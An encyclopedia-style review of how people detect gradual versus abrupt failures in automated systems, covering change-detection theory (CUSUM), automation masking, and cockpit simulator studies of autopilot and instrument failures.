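# Human detection of gradual versus abrupt failures in automated systems

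## What gradual and abrupt failures are

Automated equipment can fail abruptly, reaching its full effect within a few seconds, or gradually, with an effect that starts from nothing and grows. Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, exposed 24 pilots to both kinds of failure in a light-aircraft simulator at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). When a roll servo, the motor that banks the aircraft, moved to its limit without being commanded to, the pilots reacted in a median of about 3 seconds. When the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level, drifted slowly and the autopilot followed it into a bank, they took a median of about 35 seconds to diagnose the problem.

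The 3-second figure is the time to a pilot's first action, while the 35-second figure is the time until a pilot first recognized what was wrong. In the drifting case, pilots had leveled the wings after a median of about 22 seconds, so they had typically begun to correct the bank before they could identify its cause. The gap in noticing time is therefore smaller than these figures suggest, though the published medians do not show by how much.

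Automation researchers often hold that supervisors notice gradual failures later than abrupt ones. Whether that is true depends on how "gradual" and "noticing" are defined and on the moment from which detection time is measured.

### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a machine controls a process while a person sets its goals and oversees it. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a report for the US National Research Council, traced the term to the manager of a human staff, who gives general directions and gets summaries back. Under their strict definition, a computer closes a control loop by repeatedly reading its sensors and acting on the process through motors or valves, without waiting for the person. A looser definition also includes computers that only condense data for display, or that turn one command into many detailed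 steps without immediate feedback. Under both definitions, the person plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes if necessary and learns from the result.

An autopilot is the standard example of an automated system. The FAA's *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter for pilots, describes how one works. The pilot turns a knob to a heading of, say, 270 degrees. The system uses the aircraft's present heading and bank to compute the direction of the turn and a bank angle (usually 30 degrees at most), then sends electrical commands to servos that move the control surfaces. It then holds that heading until the fuel runs out. The FAA calls the pilot's part "a managerial role" and says the pilot must keep checking that the aircraft stays within acceptable limits of altitude, speed and airspace.

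That checking is inherently limited because, as Sheridan and Hennessy pointed out, a supervisor cannot be aware of everything happening in a complex system at once and sees the process only through the computer. In the case of the drifting attitude indicator, the instrument a pilot would normally use to check the autopilot was the one feeding it wrong data.

### Fault, symptom and harm

Engineers distinguish several things that ordinary speech calls a failure. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, a glossary from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of the system from its acceptable or usual condition, and a symptom as a change in something observable. It uses "failure" only for a permanent loss of the ability to perform a required function, but researchers who study human monitors use the word for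 almost anything automation does wrong, including sensor drift. Harm, the damage that follows if nobody acts, is distinct from all of these.

Each of these can develop suddenly or gradually, independently of the others. For example, a cold store full of fruit might have an automatic controller and one person who occasionally checks on it.

The fault, the symptom and the harm all develop slowly when the rubber seal round the door deteriorates over several months. The store gets a little warmer each week, and the fruit spoils a little sooner.

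If one of the two compressors instead stops working, the fault is instantaneous, but the temperature rises slowly over days because the walls are thick and the other compressor still runs. The fruit again ages slightly faster.

Refrigerant might instead leak away over weeks while the controller runs the compressors longer to compensate. The temperature reading stays steady until the compressors are running nonstop. On the next hot afternoon, the temperature climbs several degrees within minutes, and the fruit begins to age faster. The slow fault has produced a sudden symptom because the automation hid it until the compressors had no spare capacity, an effect known as masking.

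A fault and its symptom can develop gradually even when the harm is abrupt. For example, the temperature sensor in a refrigerated fruit store reads higher every day, so the controller overcools the room. The reading on a separate thermometer by the door falls by a tenth of a degree a day. Nothing is lost until the fruit freezes, which ruins the whole stock in a single night.

A person observing the system sees only the symptom, so failures are classified here by how quickly the symptom develops. A failure is abrupt if its visible effect reaches full size at once or within a few seconds, and gradual if the effect grows slowly from nothing. By this definition, a dead compressor is a gradual failure because its visible effect builds slowly, even though an engineer with a fault log would call it sudden.

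The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which gives guidance to airliner manufacturers, similarly distinguishes "hardovers" from "slowovers". A hardover is a malfunction that moves a control or display to full displacement in a brief time, while a slowover moves it away from the correct value over a relatively long time. The main concerns with hardovers are the effects on the flight path, the people on board and the aircraft's structure. For slowovers, the FAA lists the effects on the flight path and the possible delay in recognising the malfunction.

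### Detecting, diagnosing and correcting

Detecting a failure is only part of dealing with it. In *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of research on failure detection, Gawron (2019) cites Curry and Gai, who in 1976 divided the task into detecting a failure, identifying it and taking corrective action. In *AUTOMATION*, a short statement on the field, Sheridan likewise lists monitoring, diagnosing and intervening as separate functions of a supervisor.

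Noticing a failure, diagnosing it and responding to it are separate tasks, and people can succeed at one and fail at another. Gawron describes simulated landings that Vreuls and colleagues ran in 1968, in which some pilots noticed an autopilot failure but blamed the wrong axis (pitch instead of roll, for instance) or switched off the wrong one. People can also respond before they diagnose the failure. A pilot can level the wings without knowing why they tilted, and in an aircraft that is usually the right thing to do.

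Experimenters cannot see the moment someone notices a failure, so they record a button press, a hand on the controls or a spoken report, each of which adds some delay. A study that times diagnosis for slow failures but first reaction for fast ones will make slow failures seem harder to detect than they are. The FAA's test procedures address this by counting recognition, reaction and recovery separately. In cruise, for example, a test pilot must wait three seconds after the point of recognition before starting to recover. Those three seconds exclude any extra time needed to recognise a slow failure.

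### Three ways to measure lateness

Let a failure start at time zero, and let d(t) be the deviation at time t, that is, how far the system is from where it should be. The person first shows a sign of having noticed at time T. Three quantities then describe the episode:

- Detection time is T.
- Deviation at detection is d(T).
- Accumulated error is the deviation summed over the whole unnoticed period, ∫₀ᵀ |d(t)| dt.

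For a jump of size s, the deviation at detection is s and the accumulated error is sT. For a steady drift at rate r, the deviation at detection is rT and the accumulated error is rT²/2. Invented figures for the cold store show how the three measures can diverge.

| Failure | Detection time | Deviation at detection | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 5 °C | 1 hour | 5 °C | 5 degree-hours |
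| Drift of 0.1 °C an hour, noticed the same day | 8 hours | 0.8 °C | 3.2 degree-hours |
| Drift of 0.1 °C an hour, noticed the next day | 20 hours | 2 °C | 20 degree-hours |

The person who spots the drift after eight hours takes eight times as long as the person who spots the jump, but the deviation and the accumulated error are both smaller. If the drift is spotted after twenty hours, the deviation is still under half that of the jump, but the accumulated error is four times as large. Which measure matters depends on the harm, since freezing depends on how far the temperature goes, while ripening depends more on how long it stays wrong.

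A person can notice one failure later than another and still notice it in time. Detection is too late only when it comes after the last moment at which noticing still leaves time to prevent the harm, and that deadline is usually later for a slower failure. Beringer and Harris noted that an aircraft rolling at 15 degrees a second reaches the certification limit of 60 degrees of bank in four seconds. At 1 degree a second, it would take a minute. A pilot who notices the fast roll after three seconds has one second left before the limit, while a pilot who notices the slow roll after twenty seconds has forty. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* applies this kind of deadline to automated driving, grading failures by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing.

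The same split appears without a human monitor. *Automated Issue Assignment* (2021) tested a program that detects falls in the accuracy of software that assigns incoming issue reports. The program caught sudden falls of 20 percentage points after 1.33 days on average, and sudden falls of 5 points after 2.67 days. It took longer to catch gradual declines, but it flagged all of them before mean accuracy had dropped by more than 5 points, which is soon enough if a loss of that size is tolerable.

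### Gradual, small, silent and passive

Studies that compare "subtle" failures with "obvious" ones often vary several properties at once, and speed of onset is only one of them.

Size is the easiest property to confuse with speed. The engineering review *Model-based fault-detection and diagnosis* treats the two as independent when it describes "small faults with abrupt or incipient time behavior", where "incipient" means slow-growing. A thermometer that jumps by half a degree shows a small, abrupt failure, while the attitude indicator's drift ended in a large error of 25 to 30 degrees. Size also affects detection. Gawron reports an experiment by Gai and Curry in which two pilots detected instrument errors sooner when the errors were larger. An experimenter who compares a large jump with a small drift therefore cannot tell whether the drift was detected later because it was slow or because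 it was small. Matching the final sizes only partly solves this, because even a drift that ends large starts small.

A silent failure is one that the system does not announce, whether it develops gradually or abruptly. In the driving-simulator study *Under pressure*, an automated car's turn signals did not work, which was a silent failure but not a gradual one. Equipment can also announce a slow failure once it crosses some limit. The FAA allows manufacturers to assume that a crew in cruise will recognise a slow departure from the assigned altitude, because an altitude alert will sound. It does not let them assume this for a slow sideways departure, which "may go unrecognized for a significant period of time" unless a bank-angle alert detects it. Detection times for two equally slow drifts can therefore differ greatly just because only one has an alarm.

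In a passive failure, the automation stops acting and produces no movement of its own. Vreuls and colleagues, as Gawron reports, compared passive autopilot failures with autopilots that drifted at a quarter of a degree per second during the final approach. Pilots missed 39 of 216 passive failures and 5 of 216 drifts. Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.68 seconds to detect the passive failures and 7.15 seconds to detect the drifts.

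The slow drift was therefore easier to notice than the dead autopilot, probably because a well-trimmed aircraft flies on much as before when its autopilot stops working, and leaves its path only as the wind pushes it. The symptoms of a sudden fault may thus develop slowly or be absent for a while. The comparison included no abrupt failure with an immediate visible effect, so it is not evidence against the idea that people are slow to notice gradual failures. It does mean that a delay in noticing a dead autopilot is poor evidence about how quickly people notice drift.

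### The claim under test

The claim is that people take longer to notice a gradual failure than an abrupt one, measured from the start of each failure. This applies when both failures occur in the same system and reach the same final size, and when the system's announcements and the supervisor's other tasks are the same in both cases. Experiments matched in these ways would refute the claim if they found equal or shorter detection times for gradual failures.

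The claim that gradual failures take longer to detect than abrupt ones is easy to satisfy, because any observer, human or not, has to wait for a drift to grow large enough to see. A stronger claim is that slow change is itself harder for people to notice, so they miss a drift even after it reaches a size they would have caught as a jump, perhaps because their sense of what is normal moves with the drift (a moving baseline). If people noticed slow drifts at the same deviation as fast ones, or at a smaller one, the stronger claim would be wrong, but the first would still hold.

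Evidence on both kinds of failure comes from detection theory, simulator experiments, accident investigations, and laboratory studies of perception, sustained monitoring and advice that becomes less reliable. Tests of warnings and displays offer evidence on what helps supervisors, and records of AI systems whose behaviour changed offer evidence on how far the findings apply beyond cockpits and control rooms.

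## How long detection should take in theory

Any observer has to wait for a drift to grow, so we can judge whether people are slow to detect one only if we know how long a perfect observer would take. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Readings arrive one after another, their distribution changes at an unknown moment, and the observer has to raise the alarm soon after the change while raising few false alarms before it.

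### Adding up noisy evidence

Suppose an instrument's readings average zero before a failure and m after it, with random noise of standard deviation s in every reading. One reading is seldom enough to tell whether the failure has happened, but it provides some evidence. To measure that evidence, the observer can divide how probable the reading would be after the failure by how probable it would be before. The natural logarithm of this ratio is the log-likelihood ratio, measured in nats. If the noise is normally distributed, a reading x provides m(x − m/2)/s² nats of evidence for a failure. This evidence averages −m²/2s² nats before the failure and +m²/2s² nats after it.

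The standard method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), adds these amounts together, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises the alarm when it passes a threshold h. Without the reset, a long period of normal operation would build up a large negative total, which evidence of a failure would have to cancel before the total could rise to h. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey of the field by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), reports that no other method has a shorter worst-case average delay at the same rate of false alarms.

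In a simulation, the average reading shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th reading, too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 readings after the shift. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner but set off a false alarm at reading 112. With a threshold of 5 nats, false alarms occur on average at most once in about 150 readings.

### Steps and ramps

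After a sudden shift of size m, the total grows by m²/2s² per reading on average, so it reaches the threshold after

T = 2hs²/m²

readings. A failure half as large takes four times as long to detect.

For a drift that grows by r with each reading, the average after i readings is ri, and the ith reading is worth r²i²/2s². The first readings are worth almost nothing. Over T readings the total comes to about r²T³/6s², which reaches the threshold when

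T = (6hs²/r²)^(1/3).

In *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection*, Cao, Xie and Gebraeel (2015) derived the same cube root as an upper bound on the average delay for sensors on slowly degrading equipment. The delays in 500 simulated runs came close to that bound. The reasoning also applies to other shapes of change. In *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021) proved that for an observer who tolerates very few false alarms, the shortest possible delay is roughly the time accumulated information takes to reach the threshold.

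With s = 1 and h = 5, the formulas give these figures:

| Failure | Detection time (readings) | Deviation at detection | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Ramp of 0.1 per reading | 14 | 1.44 | 10 |
| Ramp of 0.01 per reading | 67 | 0.67 | 22 |

The ideal observer detects the slower ramp much later than the faster one, but when the deviation is less than half as large. By the time of detection, the slower ramp has accumulated about twice as much error. In general, a drift ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect.

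These ramps keep growing, whereas the claim under test compares failures that end at the same size. If a failure climbs steadily to its full size over D readings and then stays there, the ideal observer detects it 2D/3 readings later than a step of that size, provided the climb ends before detection. A failure that takes 10 readings to reach 1 therefore takes about 17 readings to detect, compared with 10 for a step. One that takes 100 readings to reach 1 is the slower ramp in the table, which the observer detects after 67 readings, while it is still climbing. The stronger claim holds only if gradual onset delays people more than this calculation predicts.

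Caution and distraction delay detection of a step proportionally more than detection of a ramp, because a ramp keeps growing and becomes easier to detect. Doubling the threshold to 10 doubles the detection time for the step, to 20 readings, but lengthens it for each ramp by only a quarter. An observer who looks at one reading in ten takes 100 readings to detect the step and 31 to detect the steeper ramp, which by then has grown to three times the step's size.

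A fault that shows on several instruments also gives more evidence. According to the formula of Cao and colleagues, an observer with one instrument needs about 1.6 times as many readings as an observer who has four equally noisy instruments and knows they will drift together.

The formulas give averages for strict thresholds, and individual detection times vary widely. Xie and colleagues simulated a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, for which the step formula gives 400 readings, but their one run needed only 60. The ideal observer knows the normal value, the noise and the shape of the failure in advance, and forgets nothing. Few human supervisors have any of these advantages.

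### When each output is only right or wrong

The same method applies when supervisors have no dial to read and learn only whether each output was right. Suppose a system was right 90% of the time and the observer wants to detect a fall to 80%. Each error adds 0.693 nats, because errors are twice as common after the fall, and each correct output subtracts 0.118. After the fall, the average gain is 0.2 × 0.693 − 0.8 × 0.118, or about 0.044 nats per output. At a threshold of 3 nats, the observer needs about 68 outputs, which will contain about 14 errors instead of the usual 7.

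A fall to 85% gives 0.012 nats of evidence per output, so detecting it takes about 245 outputs, while detecting a collapse to 50% takes about six. These counts assume a lenient threshold of 3 nats, which guarantees only that false alarms average no more than one in 20 outputs. At 5 nats, detection would take about 113 outputs for a fall to 80% and about 409 for a fall to 85%.

If accuracy instead falls by 0.1 percentage points with each output, an observer who knows the rate of decline needs about 126 outputs to reach the 3-nat threshold. By then, accuracy is down to 77% and the decline has caused about 8 more errors than normal. The sudden fall to 80% causes about 7 extra errors before detection, and the sudden fall to 85% causes about 12. A small sudden loss can therefore cause more extra errors before anyone could reasonably notice it than a slow loss that keeps growing.

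All these counts assume that a person checks every output and immediately learns whether it is correct. Someone who checks one in ten would catch the sudden fall to 80% only after the system had produced about 680 outputs.

### A sense of normal that moves

The ideal observer compares each reading with a fixed reference, but a person might compare it with recent readings instead. Suppose the person's sense of normal moves a fraction a of the way toward each new reading. If the readings drift by r per reading, this baseline lags behind, and the gap widens until the baseline moves as fast as the readings. At that point a times the gap equals r, so the gap settles at r/a. A person who notices only gaps larger than c will therefore never notice a drift slower than ac per reading, however far it goes.

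For example, if the baseline moves 5% of the way toward each new reading and the person notices only gaps above 0.5, any drift slower than 0.025 per reading goes unnoticed. The ideal observer caught the ramp of 0.01 per reading after 67 readings. For this person, the same ramp never produces a gap above 0.2, even after a thousand readings, when the instrument is wrong by 10.

A jump of 1 is easier to detect, because the gap starts at 1 and stays above 0.5 for about 14 readings. A person who doesn't notice the jump in that time will probably miss it, since the baseline absorbs it. Liang and colleagues could guarantee detection only if the information per reading shrinks more slowly than 1/n after n readings, and the evidence here fades too quickly to meet that condition. In this example, the jump yields only about 5 nats in total before the baseline absorbs it.

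A moving baseline would therefore produce the effect described in the stronger claim, but a drift would never be detected only if the person also dismissed small gaps. An ideal observer who kept adding up the evidence from a steady gap of 0.2 would still pass 5 nats after about 250 readings.

The extreme case is an observer who compares each reading only with the one before. The average difference between neighbouring readings is just r, and its variance is twice that of a single reading. When Cao and colleagues calculated these differences for simulated data from a degrading aircraft engine, a rise that was plain in the raw readings became almost invisible.

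Experiments must determine how fast people's baselines move, and whether they move at all when the normal value is marked on the instrument.

### Masking

A drift can also go undetected because the controller keeps it off the display. Suppose a fault pushes a system off course by r more with each reading, and the controller can cancel a push of up to L. The visible error stays near zero for L/r readings and then begins to grow. With r = 0.01 and L = 2, nothing shows for 200 readings. The ideal observer needs another 67 readings to detect the fault, which has reached 2.67 by then.

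That assumes the error grows as slowly after the controller reaches its limit as the fault did before. In an unstable system, the error can accelerate instead. Masking also hides sudden faults, and one smaller than L may never show.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that people can identify catastrophic breakdowns fairly easily. But automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against it, so that trends "do not become apparent until they are beyond control". She concluded that the automation should also monitor the variables for unusual movements, and that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Graceful degradation, which means getting worse little by little instead of breaking down, used to appear on lists of what people do better than machines. Bainbridge did not want it built into machines, because it makes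 failures harder to notice.

Bainbridge's remedy has a drawback. The compensation that hides a fault also keeps the process within limits, often long enough for somebody to repair the fault, and a controller that stopped compensating at the first sign of trouble would lose that benefit. Automatic monitoring for unusual movements keeps the benefit, but it raises the question of who would notice if the monitoring failed, which Bainbridge also asked about alarm systems.

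In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989, published by the Royal Society in 1990), Norman accepted that automation can hide faults but blamed poor feedback rather than automation itself. In one of his cases, the autopilot of a China Airlines 747 compensated for a slow loss of engine power until it no longer could. Another case came from a captain's report to a US confidential reporting scheme in 1987. A flight engineer noticed that the level in one fuel tank was dropping although he was drawing fuel from another. The captain sent him to look at the wing and then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right. When the crew disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft began to roll because a fuel leak had left it about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

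Norman thought that if a first officer had been flying by hand, the officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more". The captain would have delegated control in either case, but a human colleague, unlike an autopilot, comments on the work.

His third case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on its approach to an airport on Cape Cod after the captain became incapacitated. The first officer did not notice, partly because this captain rarely answered him anyway. Norman also cited a United Airlines simulator study in which captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground.

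The Cape Cod crash supports Norman's view that a human controller can hide a failure, just as a machine can. It also weakens his thought experiment, which relies on a talkative first officer. The fuel leak raises a further difficulty because the pilots had feedback and missed it. The autopilot had been turning the wheel in plain sight, but neither pilot noticed until the engineer spoke up. Norman acknowledged this difficulty. He wanted automation that reports its own effort, but admitted that designers did not yet know how to do this without adding to the clutter of alarms.

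As a practical remedy, Bainbridge and Norman both want the machine to draw attention to unusual compensation. They disagree more about the role left to people. Bainbridge thought automation leaves the operator a monitoring job that only someone actively controlling the process could do well. Norman thought better feedback could keep a supervisor informed without manual control. In the calculations above, showing the compensating effort removes the 200 hidden readings, but the person still has to notice a slow drift in the wheel's position.

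### Pilots as sequential detectors

Gai and Curry (1976), in *A Model of the Human Observer in Failure Detection Tasks*, proposed that people add up evidence of a failure in two stages. The first stage is a Kalman filter, a standard prediction method, which forecasts each reading from earlier ones and passes on the difference between forecast and reading. The second stage adds up these differences until they reach a threshold. As Gai (1975) explains in *Psychophysical Models for Signal Detection with Time Varying Uncertainty*, his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the second stage subtracts a small constant from each difference and returns to zero when the total turns negative, much like CUSUM. Because people do not know how large a failure will be, the model uses one assumed size. Evidence therefore grows in proportion to the deviation, rather than to its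 square as it does for the ideal observer.

Gai tested the model on two graduate students, who watched a bar jitter on a screen and pressed a button when its average position changed. The change was a step spread over one second in one session and a ramp in another. Each session used four step sizes or four ramp slopes, in random order and in either direction. The table gives the extremes for both students, with deviations expressed as multiples of the jitter's standard deviation. The last two columns are calculated from the mean detection times.

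| Change | Detection time (seconds) | Deviation at detection | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 0.5 | 20.9 and 17.0 | 0.5 | 10.5 and 8.5 |
| Step of 3 | 4.2 and 3.1 | 3 | 12.5 and 9.3 |
| Ramp of 1/12 per second | 12.3 and 13.2 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 6.3 and 7.3 |
| Ramp of 1/2 per second | 5.3 and 5.7 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 7.1 and 8.1 |

The largest step was six times the size of the smallest. An ideal observer who knew the sizes would detect the largest step 36 times sooner than the smallest, and an observer who simply added up deviations would detect it six times sooner. The two students detected it 5.0 and 5.5 times sooner. The ideal observer would detect the fastest ramp 3.3 times sooner than the slowest, and the simple adder 2.4 times sooner. Both students detected it 2.3 times sooner. They seem to have added up evidence, though more crudely than an ideal observer would.

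For each student, the accumulated error at detection was also about the same for slow and fast ramps, and it was no larger for ramps than for steps. Slow change was therefore no harder to notice here than its size would explain. This counts against the stronger claim, but only for drifts lasting seconds. The students knew that a change would come in every trial, and they watched the normal process before each session, so their baselines had little chance to shift. The ramps also came in the last session, when the students had the most practice.

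*Failure Detection by Pilots During Automatic Landing* (Gai and Curry, 1977) applied the model to a cockpit. Two people monitored automatic landings in a Boeing 707 simulator and pressed a button when the airspeed indicator or the glide-slope indicator, which shows height relative to the correct descent path, failed. Gawron calls both people pilots, but according to Gai only one had flown real aircraft. An instrument failed in 90% of the runs. When the errors appeared almost instantly, the two took 6 to 25 seconds on average to notice airspeed errors, depending on the size of the error, and 5 to 16 seconds to notice glide-slope errors.

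In a second set of runs, Gai let the errors build up with a time constant of 20 seconds, so an error reached about two-thirds of its final size in that time. One subject's average detection time for the smallest airspeed error rose from 21 to 62 seconds. A detector that only adds up deviations should take at most about 20 seconds longer to detect errors that build up this way. For airspeed errors, the subjects took between 14 and 42 seconds longer.

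That result doesn't clearly show that slow onset delays detection, because Gai had also made the background disturbances ten times slower, which made them look more like drift. The glide-slope results add to the doubt, because one subject noticed those errors slightly sooner than in the first set, even though they were half as large as before and also built up slowly. Gai reported that the model fitted the data well, but he had adjusted its assumed failure size for the second set to get that fit.

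The thesis also documents several ways in which people depart from the model:

- They change their threshold. When each trial ended after ten seconds, the students detected the smallest step in under 5 seconds on average, compared with 17 to 21 seconds when they had unlimited time. Part of the difference arises because no more than 6.5 seconds remained after the step, but Gai could match the results only by letting the tolerance for false alarms rise as time ran out.
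- They do not judge each piece of evidence afresh. In a separate experiment, subjects tended to repeat their previous decision even when it had been wrong.
- They divide their attention. Gai represented this by adding noise to instruments that the monitor looks at less often.
- They lose interest. The landing subjects' enthusiasm had faded by the end of the first set, and Gai paid them four dollars an hour for the second.

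The first stage of the model may also make slow failures harder to detect. An earlier conference paper, *Failure detection by pilots during automatic landing* (Gai and Curry, 1975), described this stage as a high-pass filter, which lets quick changes through and weakens slow ones. It therefore works somewhat like a moving baseline. Gawron reports that Curry and Gai expected people with poor information to have more trouble with continuous failures than with discrete ones. Each of their experiments had only two people and failures in nearly every run, so they could not test whether this holds for monitors who rarely see a failure.

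## Simulator experiments with slow and fast failures

Gai and Curry's subjects knew that an instrument would probably fail. Beringer and Harris gave their pilots no such warning and told them that the study was about the routine use of autopilots. Each pilot spent half an hour getting to know a simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a single-engine light aircraft. The pilot then flew on instruments for a little over an hour while talking to air traffic control and watching for other aircraft. Four failures occurred during that flight, 13 to 15 minutes apart, so only the first could have been a complete surprise.

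### Roll and pitch failures at different speeds

The first study had 29 pilots. In the commanded-roll failure, the autopilot rolled the aircraft past the intended bank angle at 6 degrees a second. In the soft-roll failure, the aircraft rolled at 1 degree a second, and in the soft-pitch failure, the nose rose at 0.2 degrees a second.

The second study had 24 pilots, including some from the first, and used two new roll failures. In one, a runaway roll servo rolled the aircraft at 12 to 15 degrees a second. In the other, the attitude indicator drifted slowly while the autopilot followed it. The study also repeated the soft-pitch failure, this time with the nose falling. Both studies included a runaway trim motor.

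| Failure | Speed | Response timed | Median (seconds) | Range (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway roll servo | 12–15° a second | First response | 3.1 | 1.1–4.9 |
| Commanded roll | 6° a second | Disconnecting at once | 5.9 | 1.7–11.8 |
| | | Disconnecting after overriding | 23.0 | 8.9–53.8 |
| Soft roll | 1° a second | Disconnecting at once | 11.5 | 4.5–21.2 |
| | | Disconnecting after overriding | 26.0 | 13.2–85.1 |
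| Soft pitch, nose up | 0.2° a second | Disconnecting at once | 17.4 | 6.5–31.5 |
| | | Disconnecting after overriding | 50.0 | 15.2–76.2 |
| Soft pitch, nose down | 0.2° a second | First response | 12.5 | 0.3–73.7 |
| Drifting attitude indicator | Slow, rate not given | First diagnosis | 34.8 | 12.7–263 |

Slower failures generally took longer, as the simple claim predicts, but some published figures exaggerate the delay. Gawron gives 21.2 to 85.1 seconds as the range for soft pitch. In the full report, both figures are for soft roll. The longest time was 21.2 seconds among pilots who disconnected the autopilot at once and 85.1 seconds among those who overrode it.

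### Disconnecting or overriding

Beringer and Harris classed a disconnection as immediate if the pilot did nothing else significant between the start of the failure and switching off the autopilot. Other pilots left the autopilot engaged and overpowered it by hand, or steered through it with a control-wheel mode. In the first study, these pilots took two to four times as long to disconnect as those who did so immediately.

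Pilots who override the autopilot have already noticed that something is wrong, so their time to disconnect it greatly overstates their detection time. The problem is worse for slow failures because more pilots overrode them. Ten of the 29 pilots overrode the commanded roll, 13 the soft roll and at least 16 the soft pitch. Three pilots flew by hand through the soft-pitch failure without diagnosing it.

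Many pilots deliberately overrode the autopilot instead of disconnecting it at once. In interviews, seven said that their strategy depended on the malfunction, for example "Fly through mild failures; disconnect for severe failures". Beringer and Harris suggest practical reasons for this, such as an owner wanting to describe the fault to a technician. The pilots who overrode the autopilot in the soft-roll failure also had more recent practice, reporting nearly twice as many hours of recent instruction and simulated instrument flying as those who disconnected at once.

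The fairest comparison in the two studies is therefore between pilots who disconnected the autopilot at once in the commanded roll and those who did so in the slower soft roll. The attitude indicator was working in both cases. Pilots took an average of 5.9 seconds to respond to the commanded roll and 11.7 seconds to respond to the soft roll. If nobody had touched the controls, the aircraft would by then have rolled about 35 degrees in the commanded roll but only about 12 degrees in the soft roll.

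These pilots took only twice as long to respond to a ramp six times slower, whereas an ideal observer would take 3.3 times as long to detect it. Subtracting two seconds from each average for the time taken to reach the switch raises the pilots' ratio only to 2.5. The result therefore does not suggest that the slow failure was harder to detect than its lower rate explains. The comparison is imperfect because the fast failure came in level flight and the slow one during a descent, and because the pilots' own choices determined which group they were in.

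### How far the aircraft strayed

In the second study, the average maximum bank was 48 degrees with the drifting indicator and 38 degrees with the runaway servo, so the slow failure led to the larger deviation. But the soft pitch failure was also slow, and it moved the nose by only about 2 degrees on average and the altitude by 58 feet.

The servo figure is close to the deviation at detection, since three seconds of rolling at 12 to 15 degrees a second comes to 36 to 45 degrees. The indicator figure is harder to interpret. The instrument drifted to an error of 25 to 30 degrees, and an autopilot following it should have stopped at about that bank. The pilots probably added the rest by steering with the false instrument. The maximum also covers the whole episode up to recovery, including the time after they had noticed the failure.

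Beringer and Harris mention the larger bank together with the longer detection time, as if both showed that the subtle failure was harder to catch. The soft-pitch result suggests a different explanation, which is that pilots had lost a correct attitude indicator. In the soft-pitch failure that indicator kept working, so pilots could compare the autopilot's behaviour with it. When the indicator itself drifted, they lost that comparison, and they would have lost it even if the indicator had failed in one second.

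The times for these two roll failures are also hard to compare, because they measure different responses. Pilots with the drifting indicator levelled the wings, helped by a faint horizon between two layers of cloud, about 13 seconds before they could say what was wrong. They took 22 seconds to get level, which includes the time the aircraft needed to roll back. They may have noticed the tilt well before then, but the report doesn't give a time for their first movement of the controls.

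### The runaway trim and its alarm

The most dangerous failure in the second study was a runaway of the pitch trim, the motor-driven tab that relieves the pilot of holding steady pressure on the controls. The motor drove the trim toward nose-down while the autopilot's pitch servo pushed the other way, which masked the fault until the servo could no longer compensate. Pilots first acted after a median of 6 seconds, about half as long as they took with soft pitch, but 13 of the 24 still went into a dive, and the experimenters froze the simulator as the aircraft neared the ground or went too fast. All 24 recovered from the drifting indicator and from soft pitch.

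In one climb, the nose was 3 degrees below the horizon after 1.6 seconds, 18 degrees below after 6.7 seconds and 30 degrees below by the end. To fix the problem, pilots had to hold down a switch and then pull the right circuit breaker, which took a median of 16 seconds. Detecting the failure early did little to help pilots who did not know that procedure.

A warning tone sounded for half the pilots when the trim ran away. It made no detectable difference to the time of the first response or to the outcome. Of the 13 lost flights, seven had the tone and six did not. With so few pilots, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. A warning light came on for everyone, so the comparison tested only the effect of adding a sound to a light. In the first study, two pilots never heard the tone, possibly because they had lost some high-frequency hearing. Neither study used an alarm for the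 slow sensor failures, so the result doesn't show whether alarms help with drift.

### Dead autopilots and moving ones

In *Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information*, Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues (1968) had 18 experienced pilots each monitor 39 landing approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator. In a passive failure, the autopilot stopped responding in pitch or roll. In a "softover", it also moved the controls slowly in the wrong direction, at a nominal 0.25 degrees a second. The experimenters recorded a miss if the pilot did not spot the failure within 30 seconds. Otherwise, they timed how long the pilot took to name the failed axis and disconnect it.

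The 39 passive failures and 5 drifts that the pilots missed, out of 216 each, were spread across three levels of warning:

| Warning | Passive failures missed | Mean time (seconds) | Drifts missed | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 72 | 15.7 | 2 of 72 | 7.2 |
| Caution light | 16 of 72 | 14.3 | 2 of 72 | 6.8 |
| Caution light and a panel naming the failed axis | 2 of 72 | 8.4 | 1 of 72 | 7.2 |

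The caution light came on five seconds after the failure, and pilots took another nine seconds on average to deal with a passive failure. They were slightly faster with the light, but the difference was not statistically significant. Vreuls and colleagues suspected that the light made pilots guess, because misses fell while wrong responses and false alarms rose slightly. When a panel showed which axis had failed, pilots responded about three seconds after the warning. Much of the delay with passive failures therefore seems to have been diagnosis, which a general warning light does little to shorten.

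Practice may explain part of the improvement, since every pilot first flew the approaches without warnings. But it cannot easily explain why pilots did so much better with the panel than with the light, because they took those two conditions in alternating order.

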